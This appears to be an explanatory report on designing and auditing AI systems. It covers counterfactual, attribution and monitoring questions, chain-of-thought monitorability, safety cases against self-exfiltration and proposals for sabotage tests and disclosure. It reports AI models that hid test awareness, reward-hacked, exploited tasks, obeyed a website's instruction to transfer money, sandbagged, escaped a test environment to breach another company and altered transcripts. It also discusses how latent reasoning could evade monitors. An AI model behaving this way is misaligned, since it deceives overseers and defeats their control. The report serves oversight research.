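# Choosing an AI system's architecture by the audit questions it must answer

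## Three kinds of audit question and what answering them requires

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by someone who needs to know how it behaves. Regulators, independent evaluators and the companies that run such systems all carry out audits, and people affected by an automated decision often want the same information. An audit question is anything that one of them needs to know about the system or one of its decisions. Auditors can answer some of these questions by testing the finished system on many cases. Other answers depend on the system's architecture, meaning its parts and the paths by which information passes between them, which developers fix before they train it. Researchers disagree about whether developers should write the audit questions first and constrain the architecture to match, or build freely and test the result.

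Suppose a lender sends each loan application, as text, to a language model on another company's servers. The text includes the applicant's income, debts and postcode, and a short covering letter. The model writes some reasoning and then a verdict. One applicant, who earns £30,000 a year, is refused. If she asks what change would have led to approval, she is asking a counterfactual question, which is about what the system would have done if an input or an internal part had been different. If the lender's risk officer asks which line of the application, which component of the model or which past loans in the training data led to the refusal, that is an attribution question. If a regulator asks whether the model was using a forbidden factor, such as religion or race, while it processed the application, that is a monitoring question, which is about what a system is doing or planning while it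 runs.

### How a language model reaches a verdict

The lender's model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. For each input, every unit computes a number, called an activation, from the numbers that reach it and passes the result on. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, the algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes on its examples.

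Developers choose how many layers a model has and which parts feed into which, and training then determines what passes between those parts. Two lenders could train the same architecture on different loan books and get one model that relies heavily on postcodes and another that doesn't use them. A developer can promise an architecture before training, but nobody can check what the model has learned until afterwards.

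Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The activations for each token pass through a series of layers, and at each layer a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer. Many current models use this process to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

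Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model can depend on this text to solve a problem. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return to the lower ones only through a token the model has written. A 48-layer model can therefore take at most 48 layer-steps in a row before its work has to pass through text. For a long enough problem, the chain of thought is the model's working memory, and by default people can read it. Korbak and colleagues caution that some of the relevant reasoning may still go unwritten, and that on a problem short enough to fit within the layers, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, not because it needs the text. A one-page loan application could well be such a problem. The argument also depends on the architecture, since latent-reasoning designs carry long reasoning in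 activations without writing it down.

### The questions in detail

A well-known way to answer the applicant's question is a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. The paper defines such an explanation as a statement that the system returned a score because certain variables had particular values, and that it would have returned a given different score if those values had been changed in a stated way, with everything else constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. In practice, several answers may help the applicant more than the single closest one, because some things are easier to change than others. For example, she may be able to ask for a smaller loan but not to raise her salary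 by half.

Anyone who can rerun the model on an edited application can look by trial for a change that would have led to approval, without seeing inside the model. The result describes only the model's behaviour and doesn't show that people who earn £45,000 are better risks. Counterfactual questions about the model's internal parts are harder to answer. To learn whether the model would have approved the loan if some group of units had been inactive, someone has to change the activations.

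*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to training data and to model components, and finds that much the same techniques work for all three. The simplest is to remove something and see whether the verdict changes. The risk officer can blank out one line of the application at a time, or disable one model component at a time. For training data, this means taking one past loan out of the training set, retraining the whole model and comparing the results, then repeating this for every loan. A method that also allows for interactions between records has to consider 2ⁿ subsets of *n* records, so researchers approximate.

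Attribution by removal in effect combines the answers to many counterfactual questions, so attribution and counterfactual questions overlap. But the applicant wants to know what to change, while the risk officer wants to know where the fault lies. Different attribution methods can also give the risk officer conflicting explanations of the same verdict, whereas the applicant can check a proposed counterfactual by running the system on it.

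To answer the regulator's question, an overseer can look first at the model's chain of thought. A model's monitorability is how well an overseer can detect properties of its behaviour from what it exposes, chiefly this text. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on lending by giving seven language models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused one application and approved the other, citing the same debt-to-income ratio both times. It treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion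 as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the verdict flipped.

A regulator who had only read the reasoning would have missed most of this. The paired test detected it, but the test shows an influence across many files and can't establish whether religion changed the verdict in a particular one. The forbidden factor may also enter by proxy. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audits mortgage underwriting by language models on real applications, using a prompt that never mentions race. The auditors vary the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood and keep the finances the same. They compare the reasons for refusal as well as the refusals, since a model can approve two groups equally often and still make reapplying harder for one of them.

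Even when tests of a system's outputs find no problem, the monitoring question may remain open. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied a model's mortgage decisions on matched applications whose names suggested different races, and found no difference in treatment. The model's activations still differed by race, and when the researchers fed that difference back in at sensitive layers, decisions reversed. The model seems to have learned to suppress the signal, so the reversals are not evidence that it relied on race in ordinary use. But tests of ordinary outputs cannot distinguish a suppressed factor from an absent one, and a suppressed factor can return after further training or a hostile prompt.

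### What an answer needs

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) treats transparency as a relation between a system and the questions that a person in a given role legitimately has, and defines it formally. A question is answerable when the system's structure, the records and the person's access are together enough to settle it. The information must exist in the system's structure, and the person asking must have access to it. If the question is about a particular past decision, someone must also have recorded the information or be able to reproduce it. Each of these conditions can fail in the lending case.

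Suppose the risk officer asks which past loans led to the refusal. In an ordinary network, training on each loan adjusts the same shared weights, so the finished model does not store each loan's contribution separately. Without retraining, the risk officer can get only an estimate, even with better logs and full access to the weights.

Records fail in a more mundane way when replaying a decision gives a different answer. Suppose the applicant complains eight months later, the lender runs her application again, and this time the model approves it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes the same problem in trading, where an auditor who gets a different answer on replay cannot tell whether the cause is random token sampling, a new model version or a changed input. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), hosted models vary even at temperature 0,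 the setting meant to remove random choice, because rounding errors depend on how the provider batches requests. A model that runs locally, on one request at a time with a fixed random seed, gives the same answer on every replay.

The hosted model may also have changed or been retired. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) reports different behaviour under the same model name, and notes that manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least ten years, while providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice. Disclosing the model does not solve this problem. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines the social network's published code, concludes that releasing the prompts and weights of the language model that labels posts would not make its labels reproducible.

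So the lender has to record more than "refused" at the time of the decision. *Brain API* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, lists six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision. An auditor with only an ordinary log, which holds one proposal and one verdict, could not answer four of them, including what else the system had considered and whether anyone could re-derive the decision. For the loan, a sufficient record would hold at least the exact input text, the model version and settings, the output, and any human override.

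Even if the provider keeps a perfect record, the applicant may have access only to a two-line letter. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the system and see its outputs. White-box access covers weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, training data and internal test results. Answering the risk officer's question about past loans requires outside-the-box access.

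The limits can be severe in practice. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked on seven agreed questions for six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

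More access helps with some audit questions more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained thousands of small classifiers and simulated auditors with different resources. Extra queries and computing power helped the auditors more than access to the model's internals when they estimated the gap in average predictions between two groups. But they needed access to the hidden layers to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real response to a query with its response to another input. These were toy models trained on synthetic data, so the relative benefits of each resource may not carry over to a large language model, but a lender's regulator would face both tasks.

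Failures of records and access are easier to repair than gaps in the structure of a trained network, which generally require rebuilding the model. Brännström and colleagues studied a recruitment tool that a municipality was thinking of adopting. Recruiters and managers chose candidates in meetings that left no formal record, and the tool's output did not show whether software or a human had scored a candidate. After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions and the provider had to disclose the human scoring, neither of which required rebuilding a model.

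### Explanations inside and outside the computation

Developers can make a model understandable in two broad ways. Post-hoc interpretability uses separate tools to explain a model that has already been trained, while intrinsic interpretability makes the model understandable through its own structure. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two with a test called causal necessity. In an intrinsic design, the readable parts belong to the computation that produces the output, so changing them directly changes the output.

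Suppose the risk officer trains a second, smaller program to read the lender's model's activations and report how much weight "existing debts" carried. Overwriting that report doesn't change the loan verdict, so the tool is post-hoc. A different model might first compute labelled scores for income, debts and repayment history, then derive its verdict from those scores alone. If she lowers the debt score, the verdict may flip, because the explanation is part of the computation. Gao and colleagues argue that the weakness of post-hoc tools is a fidelity gap between the explanation and what the model computes. Tools that intervene on activations narrow the gap, but they produce many small findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

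The test is less strict than it looks. Some designs keep the readable scores but add a side channel, which carries further, unlabelled information to the verdict to preserve performance. Gao and colleagues still class these designs as intrinsic, with some loss of fidelity. That loss could be decisive for a regulator worried about religion or race, because the forbidden factor might reach the verdict through the side channel without showing in the labelled scores. The chain of thought is also a mixed case, since it lies on the path to the verdict for long problems but may not for short ones.

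### The dispute

Those who would choose the audit questions before building a system base their case on its structure. Brännström and colleagues observe that an AI system's structure determines, before deployment, what a recruiter can interpret or a candidate can contest, and they conclude that people's information needs should become design goals. Those who would test the finished system rely on outcome tests, which a trained model must pass before use whatever its architecture. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) favours black-box audits in one respect, because auditors need not devise a new one when developers change the architecture. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend their method because auditors don't have to list biases in advance, and in the loan task it found a preference for formal writing that a demographic checklist would have missed. Korbak and colleagues warn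 that new architectures could remove the chain of thought as a source of evidence, which supports the first side, but also that firm commitments to preserve it in its current form could rule out better safety methods, which supports the second. The two sides disagree about what theory proves about which models can answer which questions efficiently, whether designed-in structure delivers the promised answers after training, and how much it reduces performance and adds to costs. They also disagree about whether an architecture commitment, a promise before training to build or not to build certain architectures, would survive competition, and about who should choose the questions.

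## The case for fixing the questions before the design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made one of the best-known arguments for deciding in advance what people will need to understand. In areas such as bail, parole and medicine, developers often build an opaque model and then explain it with a second, simpler one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that they should instead constrain the first model so that people can read the decision rule itself.

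### Rudin's argument about faithfulness

If a separate explanation matched the original model on every input, it could replace the model. So any simpler stand-in for a model that is too complicated to read must be wrong somewhere. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can't trust it or the model.

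An explainer that matches the model's verdict but relies on the wrong factors is a worse problem than one that gets the verdict wrong. If the explainer predicts approval for a loan that the model refused, the lender's risk officer can see the mismatch and discard the explanation. When the verdicts match, she has no such warning. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that race contributed to them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can closely reproduce the scores of one that uses only age and criminal history. COMPAS may not use race, and outsiders cannot check because its formula is a trade secret.

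Attribution and monitoring questions are about what happens inside the model, so an explainer that only predicts the model's outputs cannot settle them. Counterfactual questions about inputs have less of this problem, because an auditor can check the answer by rerunning the model. Rudin still thinks counterfactual explanations are not enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and a judge who knows something missing from the data cannot tell how much it should change the score.

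For the COMPAS task, Rudin offers a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida records. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A 22-year-old with two prior offences can see which rule applied to him and that one offence fewer would have changed the prediction. A judge can see that no rule mentions the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know. Prior offences can still act as a proxy for race, and only a test across many people would show how much.

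Readability enters this method as part of what the algorithm minimises:

error rate + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate on the training data by at least one percentage point. Someone must therefore decide what counts as readable before running the algorithm, and Rudin stresses that this depends on the field. A short list of rules may suit a judge, while comparisons with known cases may work better for images.

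Rudin proposes a mandate against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were. The stronger mandate applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists. Rudin expects to find one for most problems whose data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and income, but no known short list of rules can write software or hold a conversation. For large language models, the realistic aim is to keep one part of the computation readable while the rest remains opaque.

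### Written reasoning at the frontier laboratories

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, argued for protecting the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. They pointed out that developers mostly reward the final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded. A model therefore has little direct incentive to make its reasoning look harmless, and the text may include things that a polished answer would leave out. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, and have explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to.

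In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) calls it luck that overseers can read a model's reasoning, because ten years earlier researchers had expected agents to reason in long lists of numbers that overseers couldn't read. Korbak lists several ways overseers could lose this ability. The text may drift away from ordinary English during long training, or developers may train it, directly or indirectly, to look good. Korbak finds it "probably most worrying" that the field might move to architectures that reason without text. If the text deteriorates during training, a developer can return to an earlier saved version of the model, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, but this doesn't help if the architecture itself lets the model reason without writing.

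Their recommendation about architecture is mild. Developers should consider whether to proceed with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and if they deploy it, they should record the decision in the system card, the safety document published with the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, went further in its January 2026 *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It advises developers, all else equal, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial thought until interpretability methods can provide similar insight, and to count the loss of monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent-reasoning designs.

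The Forum qualifies this advice heavily. It describes monitoring as one layer of defence and "not a silver bullet", because a monitor will miss harms that need no complex reasoning, and very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. It says other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, future research might favour training the reasoning text directly, even if that makes monitoring somewhat less effective. The preference for written reasoning also no longer applies if interpretability catches up. The Forum's example of putting monitorability first is a developer declining a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It doesn't discuss a change that would make the model far more capable, which a company would be most tempted to accept.

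In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 2025 paper's authors, wrote that the paper created common knowledge of the danger but didn't commit anyone to anything. Another participant, Jacob Hilton, approved of the paper's focus on weighing harms to safety because, he said, people tend to cross safety-motivated lines when doing so makes models more capable or poses no serious immediate danger. Kokotajlo thought such lines were worth defending even if companies later cross them.

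### Arguments for a commitment before training

An architecture commitment would turn the Forum's preference into a promise. Its supporters gave their reasons in an online exchange, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026) (neuralese is another word for latent reasoning). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, also an author of the 2025 paper, had proposed an outcome test of whether a model could carry out sabotage without a monitor catching it. A commenter tentatively preferred this test to no commitment, but argued that companies should also promise not to train neuralese models.

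The commenter mainly worries that safety staff will rarely win a dispute about a model that already exists. By then many people have worked hard on it, and the company has strong reasons to use it. Staff can also dispute the test results, because they may disagree about how hard the testers should have tried to bring out a hidden ability, or whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The commenter expects these arguments to recur with every model and to end in favour of deployment. If the architecture is at fault, the full remedy is to go back to the old one and pay for another training run, but a company is more likely to try a little fine-tuning and then argue about whether that was enough.

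*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, makes a similar point. It asks companies to report on promising research prototypes as well as released models, partly because an architecture is easier to abandon early. It also asks each company to state publicly what evidence it would need to conclude that a suspect architecture does not reduce monitorability. Staff would then argue about the standard of proof before they had a particular model to defend. This would help with the commenter's problem even at a company that refused to rule out any design.

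The commenter also objects that tests look only for a few behaviours someone has thought of, whereas a monitor who reads a chain of thought may notice something nobody was looking for. This objection applies less to open-ended searches such as the one by Arcuschin and colleagues, but even that search started from a decision the researchers had chosen to study. A readable record is more useful to an overseer who doesn't know which decision to examine.

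Another participant replied that it would be easier to remove a latent-reasoning design from the next model once there was clear evidence of harm. The commenter agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would come in time, because the new architecture might at first change only how fast models improve at unwritten reasoning. Suppose the first models of both designs can do four-minute tasks without writing anything, and each later generation adds one minute under the old design and two under the new. By the fourth generation, the old design has reached seven minutes and the new one ten. If the test is accurate only to within a minute either way, the results don't clearly separate until that generation. By then the company may have built its research around the new design.

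This scenario is a conjecture, which the commenter illustrated with a cartoonish graph rather than measurements. If it is right, a ban that waits for proof will come too late. But an early ban might make a company give up a useful and harmless design if the conjecture is wrong.

A promise also needs a clear boundary. One participant in the exchange thought terms such as neuralese were too vague for rules to be enforced consistently. Another said the term covered two different problems. The first is that training may make an ordinary transformer's written reasoning unreadable, which this participant considered certain to need attention. The second is that developers may adopt architectures with no upper limit on unwritten serial reasoning, which the participant thought less likely to be a problem, at about 25%, but potentially much more dangerous. Such architectures have a precise mathematical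 definition, so an architecture commitment could rule them out, but it would not stop an ordinary transformer's written reasoning from becoming unreadable.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes four kinds of argument, from the easiest to make to the hardest. A developer can argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would reliably choose not to, or that another trusted AI system has judged it safe.

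Developers have mostly argued that their models are safe because they are unable to cause serious harm, which gets harder to argue as models improve. Schulz gives two signs of this from 2025: Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of its weapons-related abilities, and OpenAI added monitors to GPT-5 that screen its output for dangerous biological and chemical information. Once a model might be capable of serious harm, the developer has to show that safeguards would prevent it, and a safeguard that relies on reading the model's reasoning works only if the model produces readable reasoning.

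Developers have a reason to draft the safety case before they choose an architecture. If the architecture makes a necessary claim false, later testing cannot make it true, and the developer must find a different argument or build a different model. An early draft would identify that claim while the design was still easy to change.

### A small safety case, worked

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in its own data centre and wants to show that the agent could not copy its own weights to an outside server unnoticed. Schulz sketches a safety case for this danger, known as self-exfiltration. Its main claim is that the agent would need to plan the theft at length and that a monitor would flag the plan. This claim rests on three sub-claims, and only some of the evidence for them is available before training.

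| Sub-claim | Evidence available before training | Evidence that needs the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: the agent cannot plan the theft without writing | The design, which shows how many steps can go unwritten | Failure at theft tasks when testers prevent it from writing |
| Faithful text: the writing reveals the plan | The training method, and results from earlier models | Attempts to make the agent plan in text that looks innocent |
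| Competent monitor: the monitor flags the plan | Detection rates on plans planted in earlier models' text | Detection rates on the agent's own text |

For the architecture sub-claim, Schulz requires a system that works in language, computes for longer than a single pass through its layers, and leaves a record that people can read directly or in translation. The company can check most of this from the design. It can also calculate the opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps the agent can take without passing through something readable. That figure doesn't show what the agent can accomplish in those steps, so testers must also run the trained agent on the theft tasks while preventing it from writing out its reasoning.

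The test will overestimate an agent's ability to reason without writing if the agent puts intermediate steps in its final answer, because it is still reasoning in text. The test may underestimate that ability if the agent deliberately underperforms, or if it can't produce meaningless filler words, which help some models by allowing extra computation. An underestimate is more dangerous here, because the company would wrongly conclude that the agent needs to write its plan down.

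For the faithful-text sub-claim, Schulz requires only that the agent can't reason about the theft without giving itself away in its writing. The agent may still write irrelevant remarks or do harmless work without writing anything. The training method offers some early evidence of whether the claim holds. Redwood's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* treats text as readable partly on the basis of whether the model learned to imitate human writing or to produce text that looks good to people, with only weak incentives towards anything else. But readable text can still mislead. The Forum advises against training chains of thought to "look nice" because a model's written thoughts might then diverge from its actions. The company therefore needs to test the trained agent for concealment, whatever training method it used.

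The monitor is the easiest part to prepare early. Staff can plant theft plans in text from earlier models and count how many the monitor catches. The company would have to repeat this test on the new agent, which may write differently from its predecessors. People could read the agent's text during a limited trial, but an agent in wide use produces too much for them to read, so the company would need an automated monitor.

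Suppose the company estimates that 1% of theft attempts would go unseen because the agent planned without writing, 2% because its text hid the plan, and 5% because the monitor missed a readable plan. These failures don't overlap, so 8% of attempts would go unseen. A better monitor could reduce that figure. But if a latent-reasoning architecture raised the unwritten share to 30%, the monitor would miss 30% of attempts even if it were perfect and the agent's text never hid a plan.

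The company could still save its argument by finding a way to read the latent reasoning. Schulz allows designs that reason without text if someone can translate their internal states, and the Forum's advice likewise no longer applies once interpretability provides similar insight. Without such a translator, the design alone can defeat this safety case before training begins, but even a suitable design can't complete it because all three sub-claims still need tests on the trained agent. The case therefore supports the commenter's proposal to combine an architecture commitment with an outcome test better than it supports a commitment alone. It also covers only one danger. If the agent could do serious harm with little planning, such as by deleting a critical database with one command, the company would need a separate argument that didn't depend on reading its reasoning.

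## The case for judging the finished model or disclosing the design

Evan Hubinger thinks the main reason to worry about latent reasoning, or about training a model's chain of thought to look good, is that either could help a model hide sabotage from its overseers. Sabotage here means secretly working against the developer, for example by planting a flaw in the company's security software. In 2026 Hubinger proposed testing for this directly and leaving the choice of architecture to the developer.

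### Hubinger's test

Under the proposal, a company would use a new model internally only if the model could not carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it. Testers would first try hard to bring out the model's ability to evade the monitor. They would then give the model an ordinary job and a harmful side task while a monitor of similar ability watched. Because this tests what the model can do, a model that never chooses sabotage on its own could still fail. The monitor could use any interpretability method that the company uses in practice, but not one that exists only in a research paper.

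Current models cannot do this because difficult sabotage takes more reasoning than they can do without writing it down, and because they are not very good at controlling what they write. Hubinger regards this inability as the most important argument in the risk reports that AI companies publish. A new architecture could remove the first obstacle, and a new training method could remove the second. Either change should show up in the test result, even if nobody outside the company knows what changed.

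Hubinger hopes both sides of the dispute could accept this test. People who defend the contested methods mostly say oversight won't suffer. They argue that grading the reasoning text might lead models to write out their reasoning more fully, or that interpretability tools will be able to read latent reasoning. If they are right, their models will pass the test, so they lose nothing by agreeing to it.

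A developer whose model fails can improve its monitoring until the monitor is again stronger than the model, or undo the change that caused the failure. The company in the earlier safety case, whose latent-reasoning design hid 30% of theft attempts, could build a tool that reads the latent reasoning or go back to its old architecture. If written reasoning became uninformative in every design, only better tools would help, and the rule would push companies towards interpretability.

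Hubinger says the trickiest part is deciding how hard testers should try to get the model to evade the monitor. For now, Hubinger would train the model directly to evade it, and expects current models to fail even then. This would probably be too strict in the long run, when Hubinger would prefer testers to apply about as much pressure as the model meets in its real training. A company that lightly grades the chain of thought would then put similarly light pressure on it in the test. Someone would have to judge what counts as similar, and the company's own staff know most about the training. Hubinger does not expect a full ban at first, and suggests that companies might begin with a joint statement or some form of transparency.

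### How well the test meets the objections

Hubinger told the commenter who wanted an architecture commitment that clear evidence of harm makes a design easier to remove. That is plausible, but it concerns the next model. Under Hubinger's rule, the current model would have to stay unused unless monitoring improved, and the commenter expects safety staff to lose that kind of dispute.

The commenter's scenario, in which two designs drift apart too slowly for anyone to notice, is less of a problem for the test. By the fourth generation, the old design had reached seven minutes of unwritten work and the new one ten. If monitoring were reliable only up to eight minutes, the new design's model would fail and the old design's would pass. Nobody would need to prove that the architecture caused the failure, because the test compares each model with a limit, not with another design. Finding out so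 late would still be costly for the company.

The participant who thought terms such as neuralese were too vague to enforce supported the test, and pointed out that models already do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. Larger models will probably do more, even if developers never put pressure on the reasoning text. A ban on certain architectures would not limit that growth, but a test would, or would at least force monitoring to keep up. However, "good elicitation" and "sophisticated sabotage" are also vague terms, and a limit on how many steps a model can take without writing is more clearly defined than either.

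A third participant was puzzled that anyone still relied on monitoring after several serious incidents in which companies had failed to catch their models. In one, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger James Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running at the time. A model can pass Hubinger's test against an excellent monitor and then work where the monitor is off, so the rule would also need a check on which activity the company monitors.

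None of these replies answers the objection that tests cover only misbehaviour that someone has already thought of. Defenders of testing need tools that can find things in a finished model that nobody planned to look for.

### Reading a finished model

Post-hoc methods have one clear advantage over designed-in structure: researchers can apply a new tool to a model they built before the tool existed. If a lender designed its model around income and debt scores, it could not easily add a religion score after a complaint about religion, but an investigator with a good enough post-hoc tool could look for religion in the existing model's activations.

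In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives two reasons why such tools are becoming more urgent. First, models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so overseers may catch fewer problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. Second, companies increasingly need to investigate incidents, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, but it now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

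*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports one of the strongest results so far. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, without a preset list of concepts to look for, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

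During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An auditor who had read only its written reasoning could have missed this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than those using the comparison methods, and some succeeded without access to the model's training data.

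A description can still be wrong. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truth or readability, so the two copies could in principle pass information in wording that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with other methods. For now, the tool is better at suggesting what to investigate than at settling an audit question by itself.

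Probes, which are detectors that read a model's activations, are a narrower post-hoc tool. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that look for signs that a model is gaming its score instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. They are efficient enough to run in real time, but each one detects only what its makers trained it to detect. In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce proposes something closer to an assistant that can take any question about a model. It would be an AI system trained on a large collection of experiments on the model under study. An overseer could ask whether that model treats users differently once it infers something about their identity, and along what lines. The assistant would turn the question into a testable criterion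 and produce data that meet it. This would suit the lender's regulator, who may not know which forbidden factors to suspect, but so far it is a research plan.

The methods are also improving quickly. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It averages measurements from many positions in many texts, and some of those measurements are very noisy. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described a version in *Circuits Updates* that sorts the measurements into groups and mostly discards the bad groups. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, although they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

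There are reasons not to rely on this progress. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on finding and changing the parts of language models that cause particular behaviour, and still describes the models' internal decision-making as largely opaque. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems. In a passage Henry quotes, the team found that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working as agents with long chains of thought. A company would most need Hubinger's test to work under those conditions.

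There is even less evidence on latent reasoning. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* studied a small model that had learned to solve maths problems in its activations instead of in text. Simple existing tools were enough to show how it reached its answers, but the researchers warn that more advanced latent-reasoning models may be substantially harder to interpret. A developer can't assume from this result that it will be able to read a frontier model's latent reasoning by the time it finishes training the model.

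Post-hoc tools also require access to the model. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had no access to the main model. Henry quotes a statement by METR, a non-profit evaluator that took part in the investigation, which says OpenAI reported that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of those that METR evaluated. Better tools will not help with that model unless OpenAI can restore it. Anyone who defends post-hoc methods because they can answer unforeseen questions should therefore want developers to keep old models and give investigators access to them.

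### Redwood's three requests

The commenter who argued with Hubinger also suggested a version of the test without a pass mark, because they expected a pass mark to invite gaming and unproductive disputes. Companies would publish how monitorable their internal models are, and an outside party would approve the methods and see the full results. Publication would also let testers report experiments that are too unsettled to decide whether a company may use a model, such as tests of whether auditors notice a fault that another team planted in the model.

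In September 2026, Redwood Research made a fuller proposal for disclosure. The proposal asks AI companies for three things, without forbidding any architecture or setting a minimum score.

AI companies could regularly report how much reasoning their architectures allow without text, with independent verification. Redwood suggests reporting opaque serial depth, which a company could give as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. The verifier would not have to see the architecture. Interviews with employees might be enough, if they could also report false statements to the verifier in confidence.

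The report would cover every general-purpose model inside the company, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would also say whether their agents exchange activations directly, because a monitor that reads each agent's text would miss that communication.

Because depth alone doesn't show what a model can do without written reasoning, Redwood also suggests comparing a model's scores without it to its overall scores. Suppose that in the past, every ten-point rise in the overall score came with a four-point rise in the score without written reasoning. If a new design adds ten points overall and nine without written reasoning, outsiders have reason to suspect that it has moved reasoning out of the text.

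Redwood's second request is that companies publish their views on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, along with their evidence. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings. This would happen about every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new method produced a strong model with much greater opaque depth.

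Some of the suggested experiments resemble Hubinger's test, with testers trying harder at each stage to bring out a model's ability to evade a monitor. Others start from misbehaviour in real use and examine how much of the decision and planning appeared in the model's written reasoning. In the most demanding kind, researchers build models with known faults, and auditors have to identify what each model does wrong, what motive explains it, what triggers it and which training conditions caused it. Few tests of monitorability include that last question, which is about attribution.

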